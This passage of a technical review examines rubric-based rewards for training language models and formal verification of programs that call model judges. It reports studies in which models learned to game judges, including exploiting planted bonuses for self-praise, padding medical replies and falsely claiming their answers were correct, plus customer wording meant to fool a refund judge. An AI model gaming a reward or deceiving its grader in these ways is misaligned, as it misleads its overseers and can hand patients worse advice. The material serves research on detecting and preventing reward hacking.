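In Gunjal and colleagues' best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, so there were no separate scores to add up. Training on this rating raised HealthBench scores by up to 31% compared with training on a rating given without a rubric. However, GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. The gain was at most 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where scores are harder to raise that way.

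*Ask, don't judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) uses yes/no questions mainly for evaluation. Its system, BinEval, has a language model turn a task description into questions and takes the share of yes answers as the score. NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions* reports that BinEval's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with human ratings of news summaries, the best of the methods compared. BinEval did worse than a single overall rating on relevance, which is hard to divide into separate checks. It also uses failed questions to rewrite prompts, which is a mild form of optimizing against the answers.

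### How rare errors become common

Reinforcement learning optimizes much harder. In the usual method, the model writes 8 to 16 replies to the same prompt, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. A reply can score above average because it is better or because the judge made a mistake in its favor, and training reinforces it either way.

Suppose that 1% of a model's replies contain a phrase that makes the judge wrongly answer yes, and that each round of training raises the odds of the phrase by 10%. After 50 rounds, 54% of the replies contain it, and after 100 rounds, 99% do. A test of the judge before training would have found an error rate of 1%. The guarantees in the previous section also fail, because training changes the replies so that they are no longer exchangeable with the ones used for calibration.

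In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) observed this process by planting the errors themselves. They gave a reply a bonus if it contained certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a particular layout, and tried each bonus on two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to do so sooner when the rewarded feature already occurred mostly in good replies. They suspect that the model did not learn to exploit the bonus in the other two runs because it rarely produced the rewarded feature to begin with. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 when trained without any bonus and 42.8 before training.

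Ordinary judges have enough errors of their own. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and counted how many of them all three frontier models rejected:

| Training judge | Medical, start | Medical, end | Science, start | Science, end |
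|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% | 65% | 63% | 75% |
| Strong | 15–21% throughout | | 19–28% throughout | |

By the end of training, about two thirds or more of the progress measured by the weak judge did not appear when the frontier models graded the answers. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

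The judges made three kinds of mistakes in roughly equal numbers. They accepted a reply that met only part of a criterion, credited something the reply only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. In the bicarbonate example, a judge might treat "give a cautious partial dose" as recommending 150 mEq and award 5 of the 22 points for it. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

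Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar split between GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both graded a medical model on HealthBench's hardest questions during training. The score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%, while the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points, which would not happen if GPT-4o-mini were only too generous by a fixed amount.

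### Meeting the criteria with a worse reply

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse reply. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare the medical model's replies before and after training with the strong judge. The frontier models preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's replies on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies scored 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 2.9 points lower for concision and 0.9 points lower for accuracy.

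This is probably because it is easier to list what a reply should contain than everything that could be wrong with it. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content, so a model can earn most of the points by adding material.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. Training on medical rubrics raised a model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-written criteria that training did not use, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria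 for that case. A language model graded these replies too, so the figures do not directly measure what physicians would think.

The harm depends on the task. Without a rubric, two judges almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing to the untrained model's, and they also tended to prefer its replies in general dialogue.

### Remedies

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping related criteria and giving points for a group only if the reply meets all of them. Each group also names a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. In the bicarbonate rubric, one group could contain the dose, the reason for a partial correction and the warning, worth 10 points together, and another could contain the four criteria about the calculation, worth 13. Reply A would then get 13/23, or 0.57, and Reply B 10/23, or 0.43. Reply A would still score higher despite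 its wrong dose, because points from one group can make up for another, but its lead would be much smaller.

Yang and colleagues instead leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut works every time. They also tested the reverse, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a model's replies, but this did worse than using no remedy.

Negative criteria seem to work better when they are written in response to what the model is doing. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics included pitfalls that a language model had written in advance, and removing them made no difference. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) adds negative criteria during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies with their rewards, looks for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage,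 and proposes at most one new penalty. A judge checks every reply against the current penalties, and each one that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward.

| Remedy | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups and failure clauses | Separate physician criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Dropping about half the criteria | Medical, strong judge | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Dropping about half the criteria | Science, strong judge | 50.4 | 57.4 |
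| Reweighting the criteria | Medical, strong judge | 28.2 | 27.0 |
| Pitfalls written in advance | HealthBench | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Penalties written during training | Counseling | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Penalties written during training | Creative writing | 54.8 | 60.5 |

None of these fully solves the problem. With the grouped rubric, the model still scores far below the 54.1 it had before training. Dropping criteria slows the decline but hardly raises the peak score, so stopping training at the peak would work about as well.

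Finding that moment normally takes a stronger judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They give the model the rubric, have it write replies, and then compute how much less probability it assigns to the same replies without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. This signal tracked the frontier models' scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped improving at about the same time.

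Another remedy is to use several judges, but Mahmoud and colleagues did so only for evaluation. A vote during training would still leave the errors that the judges share and reward the model for exploiting them.

Developers can also revise the judge's instructions. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models learned to claim that their replies were correct, and the judge often gave them credit for it. The revised instructions were to ignore such claims and to quote the passage that meets each criterion. Regrading the replies under these instructions lowered their scores.

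People can also word their messages to get the answer they want from a judge. A customer of the refund program might write "I have already proved my identity" and get a yes. One customer can try only a few wordings, but a wording that works can spread to thousands of other customers, and the judge's accuracy on earlier conversations is then a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. SCOPE generates counterexamples to find some of these weaknesses in advance. For identity, checking the account record in code is safer.

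### Is a readable reward easier to repair?

Supporters of rubrics argue that people can inspect each criterion, whereas a reward model gives only a number. Mu and colleagues' experience supports this. Their first model trained on human safety comparisons refused every harmless request in the evaluation because the data had too few examples in which such a refusal ranked low. They discovered this only after training, and had to add refusals to the data by hand and train again. With propositions, they could correct a grader's prompt, and the correction applied to every reply at once.

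A rubric also lets developers look for bad incentives before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports how small edits to the untrained model's replies changed their rewards. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

But the same edits would work on a reward model, and people can find its faults by reading the replies, even if they can't read the reward itself. Baldo and colleagues trained a reward model on psychologists' preferences, and using it as the only reward made about 60% of counseling replies begin with "Okay". Another reward model, for fiction, led to stories that almost all contained the word "galactic".

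Rubrics are also harder to read in bulk. Mahmoud and colleagues' sample had about 26 criteria per prompt. At that rate, a training set of 12,500 prompts has about 325,000 criteria. Nobody will read them all, and the team used a language model to sort the criteria even in the sample.

The failures did not show up in the rubric score in any of these studies. Yang and colleagues' medical model met 98% of its training criteria, according to the weak judge, while the strong judge's score was falling. Researchers found the failures by using stronger judges, judges without a rubric, or criteria kept out of training. The written criteria then helped to explain what had gone wrong. None of the studies measured how long people take to find the same fault in each kind of reward, so the evidence that rubrics speed up repairs is mostly Mu and colleagues' own experience. A physician who reads the bicarbonate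 rubric can see that the dose is worth only 5 points out of 22, but has to think of excessive length unprompted, because no criterion mentions it.

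## What can still be proved about the program?

Statistical guarantees allow a certain rate of errors. For ordinary code, programmers can often prove that an error never happens at all. They can prove

- that every operation gets the right type of value, so the program never compares a date with a price
- that the program always stops (termination)
- that a property holds for every input, for example that a transfer between two accounts never changes their combined balance
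- that two versions of a program always give the same result (equivalence)

Nobody can prove much about a judge, because its answers come from billions of arithmetic steps that follow no written rule. But the combiner is still ordinary code, so we can prove that it has a property by treating each verbal predicate as an unknown and showing that the property holds for every combination of yes and no answers.

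### Eight rows

The refund program uses the answers to three yes-or-no questions, which can combine in $2^3 = 8$ ways. The last two columns show what the program does for small and large claims.

| Asks for a refund? | Identity proved? | Reports a defect? | Amount up to 200 | Amount over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | continue | continue |
| no | no | yes | continue | continue |
| no | yes | no | continue | continue |
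| no | yes | yes | continue | continue |
| yes | no | no | request proof | request proof |
| yes | no | yes | request proof | request proof |
| yes | yes | no | human agent | human agent |
| yes | yes | yes | **pay** | human agent |

Only one of the 16 rows ends in a refund, and the identity answer in that row is yes. This proves that the program never gives a refund unless the judge has answered yes to the identity question. The proof holds for every conversation and every judge, and it can be checked without reading any conversations. If each call has a time limit, the program also always stops, because it has no loops and makes at most three calls.

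The table assumes that `judge` returns true or false. If it returned the text "no" instead, Python would treat it as true, as it does any non-empty text. A customer with three noes and a small claim would then get a refund. A type checker can catch this mistake before the program runs.

The table can also show whether two versions of the program are equivalent. Suppose a developer saves some model calls by comparing the amount with 200 before asking about the defect. All 16 results stay the same, so the change is safe. If the developer instead moves the identity question to the top, the first two rows change, and the program asks people who never wanted a refund for proof of identity.

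Rewording a question adds a new unknown, and in some rows of the larger table the judge answers yes to the old wording and no to the new one. Only running the judge can show how often that happens. Even the same wording needs two unknowns if the program asks it twice, because two runs of one prompt can give different answers. A program that asks whether a customer has been identified, once for its records and again before paying, could pay a customer whom its records list as unidentified. Storing the first answer and reusing it avoids this.

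### Weighted sums and trees

Weighted sums don't even need a table. If a question has a positive weight, changing its answer from no to yes adds that weight to the total whatever the other answers are. The sigmoid rises with the total, so a yes never lowers the probability. The total also has fixed limits:

$$b + \sum_{w_k<0} w_k \;\le\; b + \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x) \;\le\; b + \sum_{w_k>0} w_k$$

In the readmission program, the total always lies between −2.0 and 0.5, and the probability between 0.12 and 0.62. These limits also hold for soft answers between 0 and 1. If the hospital decided to phone only patients with a probability of at least 0.7, we could tell from the limits in advance that it would never phone anyone.

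These facts are about the judge's answers, not the notes it reads. Suppose a doctor adds a paragraph about drug use to a note that already shows uncontrolled diabetes and no follow-up appointment. The answer about drug use changes to yes, but the longer note might also cause the judge to miss the other two problems. The total would then fall by 0.1 (1.2 − 0.8 − 0.5), even though every weight is positive.

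It is worth checking a decision tree for leaves that no combination of answers can reach, since they are usually mistakes. In the tuberculosis tree, no path repeats a question, so each of its six leaves can be reached.

Suppose someone adds the question "Is the patient coughing up blood?" on the no side of the tree's first question, which asks whether the patient is coughing up blood or has lost weight. If the judge's answers were always consistent, the new question's yes leaf would be unreachable. But the judge answers each question separately, so it can answer no to the broad question and yes to the narrow one. A proof that covers every possible combination of answers therefore has to count the leaf as reachable.

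### Facts that connect the questions

To exclude combinations of answers that make no sense, someone has to write down how the conditions are related and add those facts to the proof as assumptions. For example, a program that helps patients claim benefits might check whether a patient is retired and whether the patient is employed. If we assume that nobody is both, we can ignore the case where both answers are yes and perhaps prove that no patient receives both the pension form and the employer's form.

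The judge does not know about this assumption and can violate it. It may misread the note. Or the note may describe a retired teacher who works in a shop two days a week, in which case both answers are right and the assumption is wrong. Either way, the program ends up in a row that the proof ignored. It is safer for the code to check the assumption on every run:

```python
if retired and employed:
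    return "pass to a human agent"
```

The proof then no longer needs the assumption, because the code handles that row.

### When the table gets too long

Each new question doubles the number of rows, so 20 questions produce about a million. An *SMT solver* (short for satisfiability modulo theories) can avoid listing them. It takes the program, any connecting facts and the opposite of the property as one formula, then searches for values that make the formula true. For the refund program, the opposite of the property is that the program pays although the identity answer was no:

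$$(R \land I \land D \land a \le 200) \;\land\; \lnot I$$

Here $R$, $I$ and $D$ are the answers about the refund request, identity and defect, $a$ is the amount, $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot$ means "not". The formula requires $I$ to be both yes and no, so no values satisfy it. This proves the property for every amount. If the program had a mistake, the solver would return a combination of answers that exposes it.

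Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, used a solver called Z3 on content moderation policies with up to 22 clauses in words. Under one policy, a message is disruptive if

$$C_1 \land C_2 \land (C_3 \lor C_4 \lor C_5)$$

where $\lor$ means "or". The message must be addressed at a group ($C_1$) that is defined by a trait such as ethnicity or gender ($C_2$), and it must involve bias, violence or genocide ($C_3$ to $C_5$). Seven of the 32 combinations satisfy this formula, and a person could list them by hand. The longer policies have far more. When language models had to produce the combinations without a solver, even GPT-5, a model from 2025, missed more than 99% of those that Z3 can list.

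The Logitext system also looks for combinations that can't occur in practice. For example, the formula allows a message that involves genocide but not violence, and perhaps nobody can write one. Z3 proposes a combination, a language model tries to write a message that fits it, and further model calls check the message against each clause. After several failed attempts, the system rules the combination out. This can help people find facts that connect the clauses, but a failed search does not prove that no such message exists, and the clause checks depend on a language model's judgment.

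### The answer and the fact

The shop wants a program that never pays customers who haven't proved their identity. The proof shows only that the program never pays unless the judge answered yes to the question about identity. If the judge wrongly answers yes, the program may pay a customer who hasn't proved their identity, and the proof would still hold.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, divide proofs of this kind into parts, which shows exactly what is missing. Let $s(h)$ be a program $s$ that relies on an unknown function $h$, such as a judge. We first prove that the whole program has the desired property $\Psi$ whenever $h$ has some property $\Phi$:

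$$\forall h.\;\; \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h))$$

This part requires reasoning only about exact code. We then have to prove that the actual network has the property $\Phi$.

In one of their examples, a small network steers a car along a road 6 meters wide. The wind and the error of the position sensor stay within fixed limits. Let $x$ and $y$ be the current and previous position readings, both within 3.25 meters of the center, and let $v$ be the network's change to the car's sideways speed. The car never leaves the road if

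$$|v + 2x - y| < 1.25$$

A solver can prove this inequality for the network, which completes the proof. However, the condition is in meters, while the network works with rescaled numbers. Daggitt and colleagues call this mismatch the *embedding gap*, and their tool translates between the two scales.

For the refund program, $\Phi$ would be "the judge answers yes to the identity question only if the customer has proved their identity." Nobody can write this as an inequality about the network's numerical inputs. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) makes the same point about stop signs. If people could define every possible stop sign in terms of pixels, they could program a detector directly, without machine learning. In cases of open texture, there may not even be a fact for $\Phi$ to refer to.

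The table doesn't prove properties of the raw text either. It guarantees that two conversations with the same answers and the same amount get the same result, but two conversations with the same meaning may get different answers. If a customer writes "I emailed you my ID" instead of "I sent you a copy of my passport", the judge may answer differently, and the program may end up in a different row.

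The same is true of fairness. The refund program's code never uses the customer's name, but the judge reads it. If code first replaced the name with a placeholder, two conversations that differ only in the name would give the judge identical prompts. We could prove that the prompts are identical, but only for names that the code finds.

### Checking a record instead of asking

One way to narrow the gap is to replace a question with an exact check. If the shop confirms identities through its login system, the program can read the result from the account:

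```python
if not account.identity_confirmed:
    return "request proof of identity"
```

The same eight rows then prove that the program pays only if the shop's records show a confirmed identity. A thief with stolen documents might still have passed the check. But nothing a customer writes in the conversation can change the record, unless the shop lets a language model update it after reading the conversation, which would bring the gap back.

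Mazza and Levi's search for programs can also change a condition from a question into exact code, or the reverse. They use a strong language model rather than a solver to look for the programs' mistakes, so verification remains an open problem. Code can check a condition exactly only if the necessary data exist, and most conditions are written as questions because those data don't. For example, the shop's database doesn't show whether a customer reports a defect until someone has read the message.

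### Contracts

A *contract* is a condition on a step's input or output that code can check every time the program runs. *Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) puts a contract on every step of a system that turns requests into calls to software tools. Small language models handle the steps that require judgment, and ordinary code handles the rest.

In one example, a user moves a file called report.txt into a folder called archive, then writes "Search the moved report for any mention of revenue." A small model splits this into two tasks, opening the folder and searching the file, and lists which task depends on which. Code checks that the dependencies don't form a circle and puts the tasks in order. A small model picks a tool for each task. Code then fills in the folder and file names from the previous turn and the search term from the new message.

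Some properties of this system hold for every request. It always stops, because the task list is finite, the system looks up each missing value at most once, and every loop has a retry limit. It never calls a tool with a missing parameter, and it places each task after the ones that the small model listed as its dependencies.

But the small model may have listed the wrong dependencies. Another typical contract requires that any name a model extracts appear in the source text. A search for "report" instead of "revenue" would satisfy it, since both words are in the request. Bhat and colleagues use "verification" to mean checking contracts and testing on data, not formal correctness. They concede that an output can meet its contract and still be wrong, and they did not measure how often this happens. The contracts also don't cover the final reply, because a separate language model writes it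 and may ignore the earlier steps.

Even so, the checks seem to help a lot. The table shows average scores on three sets of tool-use tasks:

| Language model | Model alone | Steps without checks | Steps with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.3 | 39.1 | 77.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1 | 66.4 | 82.4 |

With GPT-OSS-120B, splitting up the work without checking it was worse than not splitting it up, probably because each step passed its mistakes to the next. Each result comes from a single run, and the setup in the middle column lacks both the contracts and the code that retries failed steps, so the contracts may account for only part of the difference.

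A follow-up paper, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026), shows how far a contract can constrain free text. In one step, a small model expands terms in a text using a fixed dictionary. Code checks that the original words all remain, in the same order, and that every insertion comes from the dictionary. This proves that the model has not invented, dropped or rearranged anything, but not that it chose the right entry. In a hospital note, "MS" could mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and both expansions would pass.

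Bhat is strictest about the step that first reads the input. All later steps rely on its output being correct, so their contracts can't detect its mistakes. Code therefore checks that every piece of text the step extracts is an exact copy of part of the input. Code can't check with the same certainty whether the step has attributed a message to the right speaker. Bhat, too, says that "verification" here does not mean formal correctness.

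A program whose types are correct can still score poorly. In one of the experiments, programs drawn at random from those whose types fit together had a median score of 17.5%. The usual search, which uses the errors in a program's output to find a better one, found programs with a median score of 65.6%.

The refund program could have a similar contract. The judge would have to support each yes about identity with a quotation, and code would look for it:

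```python
answer, quote = judge_with_quote("Has the customer proved their identity?", conversation)
if answer == "yes" and (quote == "" or quote not in conversation):
    return "pass to a human agent"
```

The condition `quote == ""` is there because Python counts an empty string as part of every string. With this contract, we can prove that the program never pays unless the conversation contains the passage the judge quoted. But that passage could be the customer's unsupported claim, "I have already proved my identity."

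If a check against a contract fails, the program must then do something safe to avoid harm. *SEVerA* (2026) describes a system that pairs each model call with a logical contract and a fallback that provably satisfies it, so the required property holds on every input. Passing a case to a human agent is such a fallback, because it never pays a refund automatically.

*VIRO* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) takes a phrase, such as "the person to the left of the elephant", and finds the object it describes in a picture. Earlier systems of this kind always picked an object, even if the picture had no elephant. In VIRO, each step checks its own result, and the program reports that there is no match as soon as a check fails.

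Some of these checks are exact. Code can compare coordinates to prove that one box is to the left of another, but this does not prove that the boxes contain a person and an elephant. To check for the elephant, VIRO uses a second network, CLIP, to judge whether the contents of a box look more like an elephant than like other common things. CLIP can also be wrong, so this check provides evidence but not proof.

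At most 0.3% of VIRO's programs failed to run. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on pictures with and without the object, was 61.1%. Programs can therefore run without errors and still often give wrong answers.

### Networks inside the specification

The approach of Xie and colleagues is to let a second network define the condition that nobody can write down. To check that a self-driving car brakes at stop signs, they train a separate network $g$ to recognize the signs and then state the rule about the driving network $f$ as

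$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}$$

A solver searches for an image $x$ for which $g$ answers yes and $f$ does anything other than what the rule requires. If no such image exists, the rule holds for every possible image.

But the rule only relates the two networks to each other, so if neither recognizes a sign covered in snow, the car drives past it without breaking the rule. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training $g$ on different data from $f$, preferably with a different design. They also suggest that regulators could supply such networks as a common standard. Solvers often find counterexamples that don't resemble anything a camera would record, so another network could limit the proof to realistic images.

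Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use words for the conditions and CLIP to interpret them. One of their rules is that if a classifier labels an image "truck", the image must match "wheels" more strongly than "ears". They first convert the classifier's internal description of the image into a point $z$ in CLIP's embedding space. If $q_{\text{wheels}}$ and $q_{\text{ears}}$ are the embeddings of the two words, the rule requires

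$$\frac{z \cdot q_{\text{wheels}}}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert q_{\text{wheels}}\rVert} > \frac{z \cdot q_{\text{ears}}}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert q_{\text{ears}}\rVert}$$

The length $\lVert z\rVert$ appears on both sides and cancels, leaving a linear inequality. The last layer of the classifier is also linear, so a solver can determine whether each rule holds in seconds.

Mangal and colleagues say their proofs are sound only relative to CLIP's interpretation of the words. To test that interpretation, they measured how often comparisons between concepts held on real images. For trucks, the comparisons nearly always held, except when they involved the concept "text". The conversion into CLIP's space is also inexact. CLIP recognized one photograph of a plane correctly, but the converted version was classified as a ship. The proofs also cover only a region around the embeddings of known images, because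 a rule that had to hold for meaningless inputs too would usually fail.

Both methods have been applied to small image classifiers. According to Daggitt and colleagues, specialized solvers can handle networks with up to millions of neurons, but language model judges are far larger. For text, a second judge can still test the first on individual cases, but without a solver these tests don't amount to a proof.

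### Translating the policy into logic

Another approach is to translate the words into logic before the program runs, so that a solver can do the reasoning. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, CAV 2026) describes an Amazon service that does this to check whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's policy. A language model translates the policy once into variables and logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. For each answer, three language models translate the question and answer into the same variables. If the translations agree, a solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules.

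In one example, a chatbot uses the solver to check whether a senior with $35.40 can afford admission to a park in the low season. Admission costs $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and 10% tax is added to the total. The senior's price is $35.75, so the chatbot answers that $35.40 isn't enough.

But the policy also lets visitors pay up to half of the fee with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar, if they accept a discount of only 25%. The fee is then $38.13, which the senior can pay with $15 of credit, bought for $9, and $23.13 in cash. With tax, the senior spends $35.34 in total and can get in. The solver found this combination, while two older language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

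An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers, three times each, without having people correct the translated policies. They report a "soundness" of 99.4%, which here means that 0.6% of all decisions were wrong approvals. By that definition, a system that approved nothing would score 100%. The table gives more detail and compares the service with a unanimous vote of three language models.

| Method | Good answers approved | Bad answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
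|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and solver | 169 of 1,131 | 10 of 558 | 5.6% |
| Vote of three models | 366 of 1,131 | 30 of 558 | 7.6% |

The solver's approvals were only slightly more reliable than the vote's, and it approved fewer than half as many good answers. Since the solver makes no logical errors, its wrong approvals must come from the translations or from mistakes in the test labels.

The translation still involves the kind of judgment that a hybrid program leaves to its judge. For example, when a passenger writes that the airline turned them away at the gate, a language model has to decide whether to set the reason variable to "denied boarding". Each new conversation has to be translated this way, even though the policy is translated only once.

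Several hours of human corrections to the translated version of an airline's refund policy raised the share of good answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The test was small, with 62 answers, and about two thirds of them had been used in making the corrections. A solver can help with corrections by proving that two rules conflict, but a person has to decide which one is the exception. Here, the solver found that one rule denied refunds to everyone who missed a flight that operated, while a later one granted them to passengers who had been denied boarding.

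Other researchers describe the same weak point. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which enforces rules written in the logic language Datalog, warns that there is no formal guarantee that a translation from ordinary language is correct. The translator may omit a clause or add a rule that the policy doesn't contain. *interwhen* (2026), which uses language models to turn policies into checking code, separates two requirements: each piece of code must match its rule on every input, and every rule must have its own code. Both are hard to meet for a rule such as "respond as soon as possible."

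Repeating the translation into logic can reveal problems. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) does this for medical device software and uses disagreements between the translations to find ambiguous requirements. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a legal rule into logic, back into words and into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent.

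If the two translations are equivalent, this is some evidence that the first is faithful, but the check can miss a misreading. For example, the airline's policy offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who traveled anyway can claim it. Suppose the airline meant to include them, but the first translation limits the refund to people who did not travel. The version in words will then state that limit explicitly, the second translation will reproduce it, and the solver will find that the two translations match.
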